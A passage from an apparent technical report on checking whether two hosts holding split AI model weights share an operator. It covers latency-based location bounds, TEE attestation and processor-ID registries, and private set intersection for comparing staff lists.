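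A tunnel needs little bandwidth if the share is a stored backup, but much more if the two hosts compute on the shares, because the gateway then has to carry the gigabytes they exchange for every token.

Traceroute often fails for innocent reasons. About 90% of the VPN servers that Weinberg and colleagues tested ignored pings, the standard messages for measuring response times, and roughly a third discarded the replies that traceroute needs. Many companies filter such messages as a routine precaution, so the owner shouldn't treat a blocked traceroute as a sign of concealment and should ask the host to allow the test.

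### How response times limit a machine's location

The owner can work out a machine's maximum distance from a landmark, a computer that the owner controls at a known place, by having the landmark send the machine a message and time the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond in empty space. Since the signal has to go there and back, the machine can be at most 150 km away for each millisecond of response time.

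A short response time proves that a machine is near. A nearby machine can also respond slowly, because cables take detours, routers delay messages, and a dishonest host can pause before it replies, so a long response time between two hosts doesn't prove that they are far apart. To prove that, the owner has to show that each host is close to a different place.

For example, a landmark near host A gets a reply in 0.6 milliseconds. The signal can have covered at most 180 km in that time, so A is within 90 km of the landmark. A second landmark, 500 km from the first, gets a reply from host B in 0.8 milliseconds, which puts B within 120 km of it. The hosts are closest together if both lie on the straight line between the landmarks:

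500 − 90 − 120 = 290 km

The two machines are therefore at least 290 km apart, and they can't be in the same building or city.

Signals in ordinary glass fiber travel at only about 200 km per millisecond. At that speed, A would be within 60 km of its landmark and B within 80 km, so the hosts would be at least 360 km apart. But a host could use a radio link, where signals travel almost as fast as light in empty space, so 290 km is the safer minimum.

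| Response time | Farthest the machine can be | Farthest if the signal used glass fiber |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 15 km | 10 km |
| 0.6 ms | 90 km | 60 km |
| 0.8 ms | 120 km | 80 km |
| 2 ms | 300 km | 200 km |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |

The test works only if the landmarks are close to the hosts. A reply that takes 10 milliseconds could come from 1,500 km away. The measured time also includes the time the host takes to prepare its reply. If host B in the example needed another 2 milliseconds, its limit would grow from 120 to 420 km, and the measurements would no longer show that the hosts are in different places. Such delays can only lengthen the response time, so the owner should repeat the test many times and keep the shortest result.

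The owner can rent a small server near each site to use as a landmark, but it shouldn't rent one from either host or a suspected supplier. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) warns that an adversary who controls a landmark can falsify the measurements directly.

Response times between the hosts' servers can also expose a false location claim. If one host says its server is in Chicago and the other says Dallas, but a round trip between the servers takes 0.2 milliseconds, they are within 30 km of each other and at least one claim is false. A time below 5 milliseconds is not enough to show that two GPU hosts share a local network, because a signal can cross 500 km of fiber and return in that time. Weinberg and colleagues, who tried a version of this test on VPN servers, wrote that such times practically guarantee a shared local network.

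Timing is least useful when both hosts are in the same city. Light needs less than 0.1 milliseconds to travel 10 km and back, and small delays in the equipment can hide a difference of that size. An owner who computes on split weights may well want the hosts this close, since the servers constantly wait for each other's messages. The owner would then need a site visit to confirm that the machines are in different buildings.

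### Why the machine must sign its reply

A response time puts an upper limit on the distance to the computer that answered, but that computer may not be the machine that holds the share (the relay problem). Host B could put a cheap computer beside the landmark to answer every timing test and forward all other traffic to a GPU server on another continent.

The solution is to require a reply that only the GPU server can produce. The landmark sends a new random number each time, and the server signs it with a secret key. The cheap computer doesn't have the key, so it must forward the number to the server and wait for the signature, which adds that round trip to the response time. It can't get the signature in advance because it can't predict the number.

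Weinberg and colleagues didn't have signed replies. They point out that a VPN server, which sits between the tester and the landmark, could forge early replies to make a distance look shorter than it is. None of the VPN services had a reason to do this at the time, but a GPU host that wanted to hide its supplier would.

An ordinary key file doesn't solve the problem, since the host's administrators could copy it to the cheap computer. The owner can use a trusted execution environment (TEE) to protect the key:

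1. The owner's software starts inside the TEE and creates a secret key there.
2. The processor produces an attestation report with the processor's identity, a measurement of the software and a fingerprint of the matching public key. Intel's reports have a 64-byte field in which the software can put such a fingerprint.
3. The owner checks that the software is its own program, which won't give the key to another machine.
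4. The landmark sends a random number and starts its clock. The software signs the number and returns it.
5. The landmark checks the signature, repeats the test and keeps the shortest time.

A modern processor can make such a signature in less than a tenth of a millisecond, which adds under 15 km to the limit. The separate security chips on many servers are much slower, so they shouldn't answer the timed messages themselves. The result applies only to the moment of the test, because some clouds can move a running virtual machine and its keys to another server.

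### False locations among VPN services

The VPN study is the best evidence that sellers of computing services misstate locations when few customers check. It began after Zachary Weinberg used a VPN server that was supposedly in Saudi Arabia to find out which websites people there could see. According to Carnegie Mellon University, a gambling site that should have been blocked loaded normally because the server was in Germany.

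Weinberg and colleagues then tested 2,269 servers that seven VPN services claimed were spread across 222 countries and territories. Their landmarks belonged to RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measurement computers whose locations are known. Each response time gave a circle on the map around a landmark, and the server had to be where the circles overlapped. For example, a server within 500 km of Bourges in France, 500 km of Cromer in England and 800 km of Randers in Denmark must be roughly in Belgium.

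The researchers couldn't run software on the VPN servers, so they sent messages through them from a computer in Frankfurt. Each measured time therefore included the trip from Frankfurt to the VPN server. They estimated that part as about half the time the computer took to send a message to itself through the server. A model owner can skip this step by running its own program on the rented machine.

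| Claimed country | Servers | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the measurements | 989 | 44% |
| Uncertain | 642 | 28% |
| False | 638 | 28% |

Of the 638 servers with false locations, 401 weren't on the claimed continent. Many were in countries where hosting is cheap and reliable, such as the Czech Republic, Germany and the Netherlands. Weinberg and colleagues asked all seven services to explain the results, but every one declined to respond.

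Commercial databases that match internet addresses to places did badly at checking claimed locations. For one service, response times supported between 40% and 61% of the claimed locations, depending on how uncertain cases are counted, while five databases agreed with 91% to 99% of the claims. Weinberg and colleagues suspect, without direct proof, that VPN services influence the information in these databases. A database entry therefore can't confirm a host's location, since it may only reflect what the host's operator told the database company.

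These percentages don't apply to GPU hosting. VPN customers often only want to appear to be in a country, for instance to watch its television, so a false location may suit them. A GPU host gains less from lying about its country, and a large AI data center is hard to hide. A host could still have a motive to name the wrong building if the right one would reveal its supplier.

### Error distances and AI chips

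The circles on a map can be hard limits or estimates, depending on the signal speed assumed. A circle drawn at 300 km per millisecond always contains the machine if the reply is genuine. Most research uses slower speeds that match ordinary internet traffic, because they give smaller circles. In the VPN study, the fitted speed for one landmark was only 93.5 km per millisecond. A host with an unusually direct line could be more than twice as far away as that estimate allows. Avellar and Grunewald therefore list private fiber and fast connections among the ways to fool location tests, though these can defeat only an estimate, not the 290 km bound.

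Location estimates can also be wrong when no one is cheating. For 20 VPN servers that were almost certainly in one data center, no single place fell within all 20 estimated regions.

*VerLoc* (2021) describes a system that estimates where computers are by having random pairs time each other's replies and combining the results. In a live test with several thousand computers, the median error was 60 km. In simulations, the system resisted false locations when up to 20% of the computers were malicious. The test didn't involve AI chips, though a GPU server's network connection should behave much like any other server's.

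Research on locating AI chips is mostly meant to catch smugglers, so it focuses on whether a chip is in the right country. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) predicts country-level precision in typical cases, and potentially much better precision with a landmark very close to the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rates the method's precision as relatively low. Neither assessment includes an error in kilometers measured in a test on AI chips. Country-level precision would be enough to confirm that one host is in Norway and the other in Texas, but not to tell apart two sites in northern Virginia.

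Location checks for AI chips are close to ordinary use. Avellar and Grunewald report that a basic version already works on Nvidia's H100 chips and that Nvidia is developing its own, which times communication with Nvidia's servers. They estimate that software for the chips would cost under $1 million, and a network of landmarks another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. A House committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. If chips come with this feature, a model owner could ask a host to share the results for the rented GPUs.

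The remaining weakness is that someone could copy the key. Researchers with physical access to servers have already broken some attestation systems, and a host with a copied key could leave a decoy near the landmark while running the real chip elsewhere. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognizing a GPU by tiny manufacturing differences, which are much harder to copy than a key.

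Tee and Happel's program makes a GPU's many processing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they succeed differs from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. Each test starts from a new number that changes the race, so the host can't replay an old answer. The tester must first record each chip's results for a set of these numbers. Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s through Vast.ai and ran the program 480 times. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time.

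This method could eventually help a model owner notice that a host has swapped one GPU for another. It isn't yet a good location test, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. A host that sped up the program by 1% would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 4,350 km. Tee and Happel recognize that the timing has to be consistent, and they say the method needs tests on more GPUs and at different temperatures.

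### Identifiers that a tenant can see

Location tests need a machine with a trustworthy identity. If two hosts provide the same physical server, that identity also lets the owner reject the pair without knowing where the server is.

Serial numbers on labels are the easiest identifiers to read and to fake. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle AI servers to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, fake servers with copied serial-number stickers allegedly stood in for the missing ones during inspections. They recommend that inspectors confirm a sample by attestation from chips that are switched on.

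With attestation, the model owner gets an identifier whose signature it can check. The hardware and the host's configuration of it determine what a tenant, the customer who rents the machine, can see.

| Source | What it identifies | Who vouches for it | What a tenant can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel processor with TDX, Intel's TEE for virtual machines | The processor | Intel | The processor's ID, in a certificate that comes with each report |
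| AMD processor with SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent | The processor | AMD | The chip's ID, unless the host hides it |
| Virtual security chip | The virtual machine | Usually the cloud company | A certificate that may reveal the cloud company |
| Physical security chip, or TPM | The server's motherboard | The chip's maker | Usually nothing, unless the tenant rents the whole server |
| Nvidia GPU with confidential computing | The GPU | Nvidia | A signed report, if the host has turned the feature on |

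Intel's identifier is the most convenient for this purpose. Each processor has a unique Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), and *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that every virtual machine protected by TDX can obtain it. The host doesn't need to cooperate beyond offering TDX. On AMD systems, the host can blank out the chip's ID or have reports signed with a key that AMD issues to the cloud company instead of the individual chip.

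A virtual security chip is software that the host runs, so it can't identify a physical server, but its certificate can expose a reseller. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) reports that Google signs the certificates for its virtual security chips. If Alder's virtual machine has a certificate from Google, Alder is almost certainly reselling Google's cloud. A reseller that rents whole servers could hide this by running its own virtualization software and issuing its own certificates.

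GPU attestation is becoming available from smaller sellers too. *Confidential Compute Attestation*, a guide from the GPU marketplace io.net, shows customers how to check that their H200s are genuine Nvidia hardware. Nvidia made the GPUs at both of the owner's hosts, so proof that they are genuine doesn't help show whether the hosts have the same operator. The owner should save the individual GPU's certificate and compare it with the certificates from the other host.

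An owner must also confirm that all the reports come from the same machine. Rezabek and colleagues describe a mix-and-match attack, in which a dishonest operator combines a valid processor report from one server with a valid security-chip report from another. In their design, both reports must contain matching measurements of the same virtual machine and a key that links them. For GPUs, Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes a secure session between the GPU and Nvidia's driver, which runs inside the protected virtual machine. The owner should check the GPU through that session rather than accept a report the host sends separately.

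### What a match between hosts means

If the same processor ID appears at both hosts, both have used the same physical server, and whoever runs that server could read both shares. The pair fails unless the hosts can prove that one sold the server to the other between the two tests. A match counts just as much when the reports are months apart, such as one from Alder in March and one from Birch in June.

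Even if one operator runs both hosts, the model owner may not find the same server at both, because the operator may have thousands. Suppose both hosts secretly draw at random from the same pool of 1,000 servers. If the model owner records the IDs of 20 servers from each host, the chance that at least one ID appears on both lists is about one in three. With 50 from each, the chance is about 93%. The model owner could collect 50 IDs from each host by renting machines for short periods over several months.

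These odds assume that Alder and Birch draw servers from the same pool. If Cedar reserves one group of servers for Alder and another for Birch, the owner will never find a match, however many IDs it collects. Large customers often get dedicated servers for ordinary business reasons, so this could happen even if Cedar isn't trying to avoid a match.

### Registries of attested machines

A processor ID is more informative if somebody has published whose data center the processor is in. *Attestation in the age of AI*, from the industry body Trusted Computing Group, notes that cloud operators know where they install each device but customers can see little of this information. It suggests that operators publish a small part of it in a form that customers can verify.

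Google now lets tenants look up its TDX machines in a public registry. *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* shows how a tenant takes the PPID from an attestation report and searches for it there. A match returns the machine's region and the date Google last issued the machine's attestation certificates. The sample entry shows a machine in "us-central1" with a date in February 2026. A separate check ties the report to one customer's virtual machine.

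The registry is a good test for hidden resale of Google's cloud. The owner can look up the PPIDs from Alder and Birch without telling either host or Google why. Flashbots, a research company that works on the Ethereum blockchain, has built the lookup into its software and says that it takes a single web request but works only for Google. If a processor isn't in the registry, the owner still has to consider every other possible operator. Google's walkthrough uses a machine without a GPU, so the owner should confirm that the registry covers the GPU machines it might rent.

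Intel has proposed a system that any operator could use. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner, meaning the company that controls it. The statement should preferably give the company's web domain. If Alder and Birch both had to supply such a statement for every server, the model owner could compare the names.

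A company can sign a statement that names a different company. Bronk and colleagues leave each customer to decide which signers to trust. Cedar could set up a subsidiary with its own web domain and use that name for Birch's machines. The statements can also go out of date, because Intel's tool makes them valid for five years by default and there is no built-in way to cancel one early. A factory reset gives a machine a new ID, which makes its old statement useless, but somebody has to do it when the machine changes hands. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach add that an operator could remove an endorsed machine from its data center and the machine would still pass.

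A third registry relies on inspections by outsiders. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of companies that use TEEs, keeps a database of machines its members have checked. According to iExec's *Proof of Cloud*, no member company can approve a machine alone, and each entry ties a hardware ID to a location. At the first official inspection, members attested five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb, using random challenges and live checks of Intel's reports (zkVerify, 2025).

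This is close to what a model owner needs, because the operator doesn't write its own entry. But five machines are very few compared with the hundreds of thousands of GPUs in the neocloud contracts described earlier, and no public registry appears to cover those GPUs. An owner with enough bargaining power could ask each host for a private list of processor IDs, sites and operators, then have an auditor check a random sample at the racks.

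### Different machines with the same administrators

The main limit of all these tests is that the same administrators can run different machines at different sites. Suppose Alder's server is near Chicago and Birch's is near Dallas. Each has its own addresses, the landmark measurements prove that the servers are hundreds of kilometers apart, and no processor ID appears twice. Even if all these measurements are correct, Cedar's staff could still run both servers from one office.

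Large neoclouds fit this description. For example, two hosts that rent from CoreWeave could easily have machines on different continents, and CoreWeave could hold administrator passwords for both.

Distance makes theft at the racks less convenient, since a technician can't easily reach both Chicago and Dallas in one night shift. But if the owner doesn't refresh the shares, the two visits can be months apart.

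A clean result should therefore change the owner's estimate only slightly. If the network, location and identity tests together would detect a common operator 30% of the time, a clean result lowers a 10% chance of a common operator only to about 7%, using the same calculation as for documents earlier. The 30% is illustrative, and the true figure is probably lower for operators with many sites and separate pools of servers.

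The owner can improve the chance of detecting a shared operator somewhat by looking for traces of shared management software, which can reveal a remote team that addresses and distances don't. A match of any kind is much stronger evidence than a clean result. For example, if Birch's processor turns up in Google's registry and Alder is a known reseller of Google's cloud, the owner has found in an afternoon a link between the two hosts that months of correspondence might not have uncovered.

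## Comparing staff and suppliers without revealing the lists

A model owner can check whether one team administers machines in two different states by comparing lists of everyone who could reach a share at each host and looking for names on both. This is more direct than comparing response times or processor IDs, neither of which can show that the hosts have the same administrators. But hosts have good reasons to withhold these lists, since a thief could use them to find people to bribe or trick, and a competitor could use them to find people to hire.

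Private set intersection cardinality is a cryptographic protocol that lets parties learn how many entries their lists share without revealing the entries. For example, the hypothetical hosts Alder and Birch could learn that they share one administrator, but not who it is.

Zhai built such a protocol into the auditing system described earlier, for cloud companies that won't show anyone their full infrastructure. It compares software packages and routers, but the same steps work for lists of staff. No published account describes two GPU hosts comparing their staff this way.

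### Who belongs on the lists

Each list should include everyone who has had privileged access since the owner last refreshed the shares, whoever employs them. Comparing only current staff would miss an engineer who copied a share at Alder in March and joined Birch in June.

The lists have to come from the company that runs the machines. If Alder and Birch both rent from Cedar without knowing it, each will list its own employees, and the comparison will find no match even though Cedar's staff can reach both shares. The owner therefore needs to trace the operators before comparing lists. The comparison can then find links that company names don't reveal, such as an engineer who works for two operators or a repair contractor that both use.

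Staff, suppliers and sites should go on separate lists, because four matches on a combined list could be four network carriers or four administrators. The two hosts can share some suppliers and sites, but they must have no staff in common.

### How the protocol works

The hosts could compare hashes of the names instead of the names themselves, but this would not reliably hide the names. A hash function turns any text into a number that is impractical to reverse. The same name always gives the same number, which lets the hosts find matches but also lets Birch hash every name in a professional directory and look for the results on Alder's list.

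Zhai's protocol prevents this with secret keys and commutative encryption, in which encrypting with two keys gives the same result in either order. With two hosts, it works like this:

1. The hosts agree on a hash function and on how to write each entry.
2. Each host hashes every entry on its own list.
3. Each host encrypts the hashes with its own secret key, shuffles them and sends them to the other.
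4. Each host encrypts the list it received with its own key, shuffles it again and sends it back.
5. The hosts compare the two twice-encrypted lists and count the numbers that appear on both.

For example, suppose two hosts, Alder and Birch, each have four administrators, and Dana Weiss works for both. To encrypt a number, a host raises it to the power of its key and keeps the remainder after dividing by 107. Alder's key is 3 and Birch's is 5.

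| Name | List | Hash | After the first key | After both keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz | Alder | 12 | 16 | 83 |
| Ben Cole | Alder | 33 | 92 | 4 |
| Chidi Obi | Alder | 58 | 51 | 6 |
| Dana Weiss | Alder | 74 | 15 | 103 |
| Dana Weiss | Birch | 74 | 71 | 103 |
| Emil Novak | Birch | 22 | 84 | 31 |
| Farah Khan | Birch | 45 | 98 | 20 |
| Goran Ilić | Birch | 95 | 50 | 24 |

Alder computes 74³ = 405,224, which leaves a remainder of 15, and Birch raises 15 to the fifth power and gets 103. On the other list, Birch computes 74⁵, which leaves 71, and Alder cubes 71 and also gets 103. After the shuffles, Alder's list might read 6, 103, 83, 4 and Birch's 24, 31, 103, 20. Both hosts can see one match, but Alder can't tell which of its four administrators it is.

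The shuffling limits the result to a count. *PSI based on ECDH* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used related protocol in which each side tracks the positions so that it can identify the shared records.

Anyone could break the example by trying every possible key. Zhai's prototype used 1,024-bit keys, which have about 300 digits, and a hash function called MD5. Both are too weak by current standards. Wang and colleagues use elliptic curves, which give strong protection with much shorter keys.

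### How long a comparison takes

Zhai tested the protocol with two to four companies and lists of 1,000 to 100,000 entries. With three companies and 100,000 entries each, each company's computation took about 200 seconds. The time grew almost in proportion to list length, so lists of 1,000 names should take around two seconds.

Newer protocols are much faster. In tests on a laptop with a simulated fast local network, the protocol in *Faster Than Ever* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2026) counted the matches between two lists of 65,536 entries in 0.27 seconds, and between lists of about a million in 3.4 seconds. An older protocol that relies mostly on public-key encryption took 5.4 and 67.4 seconds. But the new protocol sends more data, so the older one was slightly faster on a slow connection.

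Staff lists are so short that a protocol's speed hardly matters. Ling and colleagues warn that one of the two data structures they tested may be unsuitable for lists of under about 1,000 entries, which would include many staff lists. A sound security proof matters more than speed. Tan and Lv (2023) broke two protocols of this kind and recovered the matching entries themselves. One, published in 2012, was the most popular protocol for counting matches.

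An owner choosing among many hosts should compare them two at a time. Liang co-wrote a protocol that compares 16 lists of about a million entries each in 5.84 seconds, but it counts only entries that appear on all 16, so it would miss an administrator who works at only two of the hosts. Comparing 16 hosts in pairs takes 120 runs, which is still practical.

### Why similarity is the wrong measure

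Zhai's system converts the count into a Jaccard similarity, which is the number of entries the two lists share divided by the number on at least one of them. The result runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. Zhai treats 0.75 or more as a significant correlation.

This similarity measure makes sense for outages, because any two clouds share some software and the customer wants the pair that shares least. Zhai tested it on four storage programs, each standing for a different cloud. The worst pair had a similarity of 0.51. The best had 0.14, meaning that about one in seven of the pair's software packages were common to both, which was acceptable because the other pairs were more similar.

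A similarity threshold of 0.75 doesn't make sense for secrecy. Suppose Alder has 400 privileged staff, Birch has 600, and three people are on both lists. There are 400 + 600 − 3 = 997 different people, so the similarity is 3/997, or about 0.003. That is far below the threshold, yet any one of the three may be able to copy both shares. Even if all 400 of Alder's staff also worked for Birch, the similarity would be only 400/600, or 0.67, which is still below the threshold.

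Two hosts should therefore pass the staff test only if they share no privileged staff. The owner should also turn off MinHash, a shortcut in Zhai's system that estimates the similarity of long lists from a sample. If Alder and Birch shared one administrator, a sample made with 1,000 hash functions would miss that person about 37% of the time.

The deal can still go ahead if the count is above zero. The hosts can find out who the person is and remove their access at one host. The owner should then refresh the shares, in case the person has already copied one.

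### When a host leaves names out

A host that wants to hide its operator can pass the test by leaving the shared names off its list. Bartusek, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Laconic PSI on Authenticated Inputs and Applications*, call this a common issue with secure computation, because the cryptography doesn't restrict what a dishonest party enters. Zhai assumes that the companies follow the protocol and don't collude, but admits that a company could declare only some of its components to look more independent.

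A host can also start with an honest list and cheat later. Suppose Birch returns Alder's list first. Alder now has both twice-encrypted lists, so it can find the matching line and replace it with a random number before it returns Birch's list. Birch then counts zero matches. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest participant can make their protocol give wrong results too.

One remedy is to build the list from records the host keeps for other reasons. Leaving an administrator off the payroll is harder than leaving one off a list made for a customer. But contractors and Cedar's employees aren't on Alder's payroll, and payroll doesn't show who has access to what. Access logs show which accounts were used on which systems, but four engineers may share one account. The logs also omit anyone who could have logged in but hasn't. The owner should ask for payroll records, access logs and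 the current list of access rights.

Another remedy is authorized private set intersection, in which a trusted outside judge approves the entries on a list before the comparison. *Re-visiting Authorized Private Set Intersection* (Falzon and Markatou, 2025) proposes a version in which one side shows the judge only part of its list. The judge still has to sign every entry, and *Bandwidth Efficient Partial Authorized PSI* (Koster, Falzon and Markatou, 2025) aims to reduce the amount of data this involves.

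These schemes are better at catching invented entries than missing ones. The judge's signature can confirm that Ana Ruiz works at Alder, but not that Alder has listed everybody. For that, an auditor has to start from the access systems, check that each person found there is on the list, and then certify the whole list as complete.

A small sample isn't enough. If Alder left out three of 400 people and the auditor checked 50 names from the access records, the auditor would have about a one in three chance of finding at least one of them. The auditor should check all 400, which is a modest job. The auditor would still miss anyone whose access isn't recorded, such as a technician who borrows a colleague's badge.

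The hosts can also commit to their lists for later inspection. Before the comparison, each host gives the owner a hash of its complete list combined with a long random number. The random number keeps the owner from guessing the list's contents and checking the guesses against the hash. If the host later changes the list, it will no longer match the hash. Zhai suggests a similar approach, "trust but leave an audit trail", in which companies would sign and save the data they used and an independent authority would occasionally spot-check it, as a tax agency does.

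If the hosts also save their keys and messages, an inspector can repeat the whole calculation and find a deleted match. But the inspection may come after the weights have leaked, and the inspector still needs reliable evidence of who had access on the day of the comparison. The threat of inspection also does little to deter a host that expects to earn more from the theft than it would lose if caught.

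Zhai also suggests using trusted hardware to confirm that each company runs the protocol correctly. This could prevent a host from deleting a match halfway through, but it couldn't detect whether someone had removed a name before the program read the list.

These checks mostly determine how much a zero count should reassure the owner. If comparing unaudited lists would reveal only one in ten hidden common operators, a zero count would lower the 10% chance in the earlier example to 9%. If comparing audited lists would reveal eight in ten, the chance would fall to about 2%. Both detection rates are illustrative.

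### Matching one person at two employers

The hashes match only if both hosts write an entry exactly the same way. Zhai identifies routers by their internet addresses and software by its standard name and version number. There is no standard identifier for people that every employer uses. If Alder lists "Katherine O'Neill" and Birch lists "Kate ONeill", the hashes will differ and the protocol will miss the match. Work email addresses and employee numbers don't help, because each employer issues its own.

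Different people can also have the same name. Pairing each of Alder's 400 staff with each of Birch's 600 gives 240,000 pairs. If one pair of strangers in 100,000 had the same full name, the comparison would produce about two or three false matches. Matching on date of birth as well would remove nearly all of them.

The best approach is to run several comparisons, each with a different identifier, such as legal name plus date of birth, passport number or personal phone number. The owner should investigate a match on any of them, because a false match takes only a few phone calls to rule out, while missing a real one could lead to the loss of the weights. For suppliers, the company registration number works better than the name. For sites, the hosts can agree on a standard format for street addresses.

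### What a host can learn by guessing

The keys stop Birch from testing guesses on its own computer, but Birch can still put guesses on its list. It could collect the names of 500 engineers from social media, add them to its real staff list and see how far the count rises. It could pick out one administrator from about 1,000 candidates in ten runs by repeating the comparison with half of the remaining names each time. Koster and colleagues note that carefully chosen lists can expose the other side's entries even in protocols that cryptographers have proved secure against dishonest participants.

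The simplest version of this attack is to submit a very short list, since a list with one name shows whether that person works at the other host. Carpent, Hwang and Tsudik, in *Element Distinctness and Bounded Input Size in Private Set Intersection and Related Protocols*, study ways to impose a minimum list length. A dishonest participant could meet the minimum by adding invented names or repeating real ones. A trusted party can prevent invented names by approving every entry, but repeated names are harder to prevent.

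Certified lists make guessing much harder, so they protect honest hosts as well as the model owner. The hosts should also agree in advance on how many comparisons they will run.

### Employment privacy law

A name with a date of birth is personal data under the GDPR, so each host needs a legal basis for using its employees' details in the comparison and has to tell the employees that it is doing so. Consent is a weak basis because employees can't easily refuse their employer. The host would more likely rely on its legitimate interest in security, and would have to show that the comparison uses no more data than necessary. In some countries, the host may also have to involve staff representatives.

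The protocol helps the host make that case, because it discloses far less than exchanging the lists would. *Outsourced Private Set Intersection for Pairwise Analytics* (Alborch, De Kerdrel and colleagues, 2026) presents a related system for a corporate group in which privacy rules such as the GDPR stop subsidiaries from sharing staff records with each other. The parent company wants to count emails between certain kinds of employee at different subsidiaries. In a test with synthetic data for a group of more than 100,000 workers, one query took about 13 minutes, plus 22 minutes of preparation.

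A match creates a further legal problem, because somebody eventually has to identify the person. Working for two hosts isn't wrongdoing, and the employee may have told both about it. Before the comparison, the hosts should decide who will learn the name and what will happen to the person's job.

### Comparing hosts that don't know about each other

Comparing the lists directly would reveal to each host who holds the other share, which some owners prefer to keep secret. The secrecy matters mainly when each host only stores half of a backup, because hosts that compute on the shares together can usually identify each other anyway.

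The owner can carry the encrypted lists between the hosts so that the hosts have no direct contact. Wang and colleagues treat this arrangement as an attack, in which someone who secretly forwards the messages learns the number of matches but not the entries. Their protocol blocks it by mixing a value from each encrypted connection into every entry, so that lists sent over different connections never match. An owner who wants to forward the lists would leave out that protection.

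Each host would then deal only with the owner, who would count the matches. Neither host would receive both final lists, so neither could find a match and delete it. The owner could also ask both hosts to add the same 20 invented names, so the count should be at least 20 if neither host tampers with the comparison. A host that spoiled a random half of the other's list would have about one chance in a million of leaving all 20 intact. This check would not detect a host that left a shared administrator off its own list.

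The hosts have to trust the relay too. A dishonest owner acting as the relay could add guessed names to the lists it carries and learn whether they match. The hosts might be more willing to accept an independent firm as the relay.

Alternatively, each host could send a disguised list to a different server, and the two servers could count the matches. Alborch and colleagues use this design, which is secure only if the servers don't collude. The owner would therefore need to find two independent companies to run the servers, which raises the same question the owner is trying to answer about the hosts. The hosts would also need a way to agree on a secret key beforehand without identifying themselves.

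### Repeating the comparison as staff change

A count of zero goes out of date when either host hires somebody. The owner could require a new comparison every month and whenever a host changes a contractor with access. The hosts should use new keys each time. Wang and colleagues show that if Alder reuses its key, Birch can compare Alder's encrypted lists from different months and see how many names stayed the same.

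Even with new keys, frequent comparisons can reveal individuals. If Birch adds one person and the count rises from zero to one, Birch knows that its new employee also works at the other host. Protocols that process only the changes save time but can make such leaks worse. *Updatable Private Set Intersection and Beyond* (Alborch, Chauvier and colleagues, 2025) reports privacy leaks in existing protocols of this type. Staff lists are short enough to compare in full every time instead.

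### Using one auditor who sees both lists

The simplest alternative is for both hosts to show their lists to one trusted auditor, who tells the owner only whether anybody is on both. Unlike the protocol, the auditor can recognize that Katherine and Kate O'Neill are the same person, ask why four engineers share an account, and notice that both hosts' administrators have Cedar email addresses. Zhai's system is also more limited in its private form, which can count shared components but can't use the full graph of how they depend on one another.

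The main reason to use the protocol is that hosts may not agree to an auditor. According to the conference slides for *Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service*, cloud companies are reluctant to share such information even with a trusted third party. Computing time matters little to the choice. In Zhai's tests with 10,000 entries per company, the private comparison took less than twice as long as a fast, sampling-based analysis by an auditor with access to all the data.

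Using an auditor also creates a new risk, because a thief with both lists would know exactly whom to approach at each host, and the auditor knows that the hosts hold matching shares. The auditor should therefore read the lists at the hosts' offices, compare them on an offline computer, and keep only the result. The owner should choose and pay the auditor, since a firm that depends on either host for business has a reason to be less thorough.

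| | Private comparison | One auditor | Private comparison of certified lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the names | Each host sees only its own | The auditor sees both lists | Each host's auditor sees one list |
| Missing names | Not detected | The auditor can check access records | The auditors can check access records |
| Different spellings | Missed unless another identifier matches | The auditor can recognize them | Fewer, if the auditors check identity documents |
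| Frequent repeats | Cheap | Expensive | Cheap between audits |

For a single pair of hosts with a few hundred administrators, one auditor is usually the better choice, because incomplete lists are a bigger problem than exposed names. If the hosts or their lawyers refuse, a separate auditor can certify each host's list before the hosts run the protocol. Nobody then sees both lists, but the owner pays for two audits. A private comparison without an audit is still useful for finding accidental overlaps between honest hosts, such as a support contractor whose engineers have accounts at both.

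## Watching for signs of one operator and responding to them

Comparing staff lists shows whether two hosts had the same administrators on one day. Between comparisons, the model owner can watch the two services for signs that one team runs both. A team that works for two brands tends to reuse its tools, because building everything twice is more work. The owner can see many signs of this reuse from an ordinary customer account.

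### Signs and their innocent explanations

Each of these signs can also appear at two unrelated hosts, so the owner needs a further check before drawing a conclusion.

| Sign at both hosts | Innocent explanation | Check that can tell the two apart |
|---|---|---|
| The same secret key or certificate | Both use one outside company to deliver their websites | Find out whether the key is also on the GPU servers, and who created it |
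| Identical system images | Both started from an image that Nvidia or a Linux distributor publishes | Set aside everything in the public image and compare what remains, such as internal server names |
| The same management tools | Both chose the same open-source program | Find out who can install updates and where the monitoring data goes |
| The same support staff | Both hired a help-desk company that can't reach the servers | Ask what those people can log in to, and compare the answer with access records |
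| Matching maintenance notices | Both are installing the same urgent security update | Compare notices for work that no public update explains, such as replacing a switch |
| Outages at the same time | Both depend on one power grid, network carrier or software supplier | Find out which part failed at each host, and whether the supplier's other customers lost service too |

Websites often give their secret keys to other companies. *Measurement and Analysis of Private Key Sharing in the HTTPS Ecosystem*, by Cangialosi, Chung and colleagues, notes that outside companies host most popular websites at least in part. If Alder and Birch have the same secret key on their public websites, they may just use the same delivery company. The same secret key on their GPU servers would be much harder to explain if different operators ran them.

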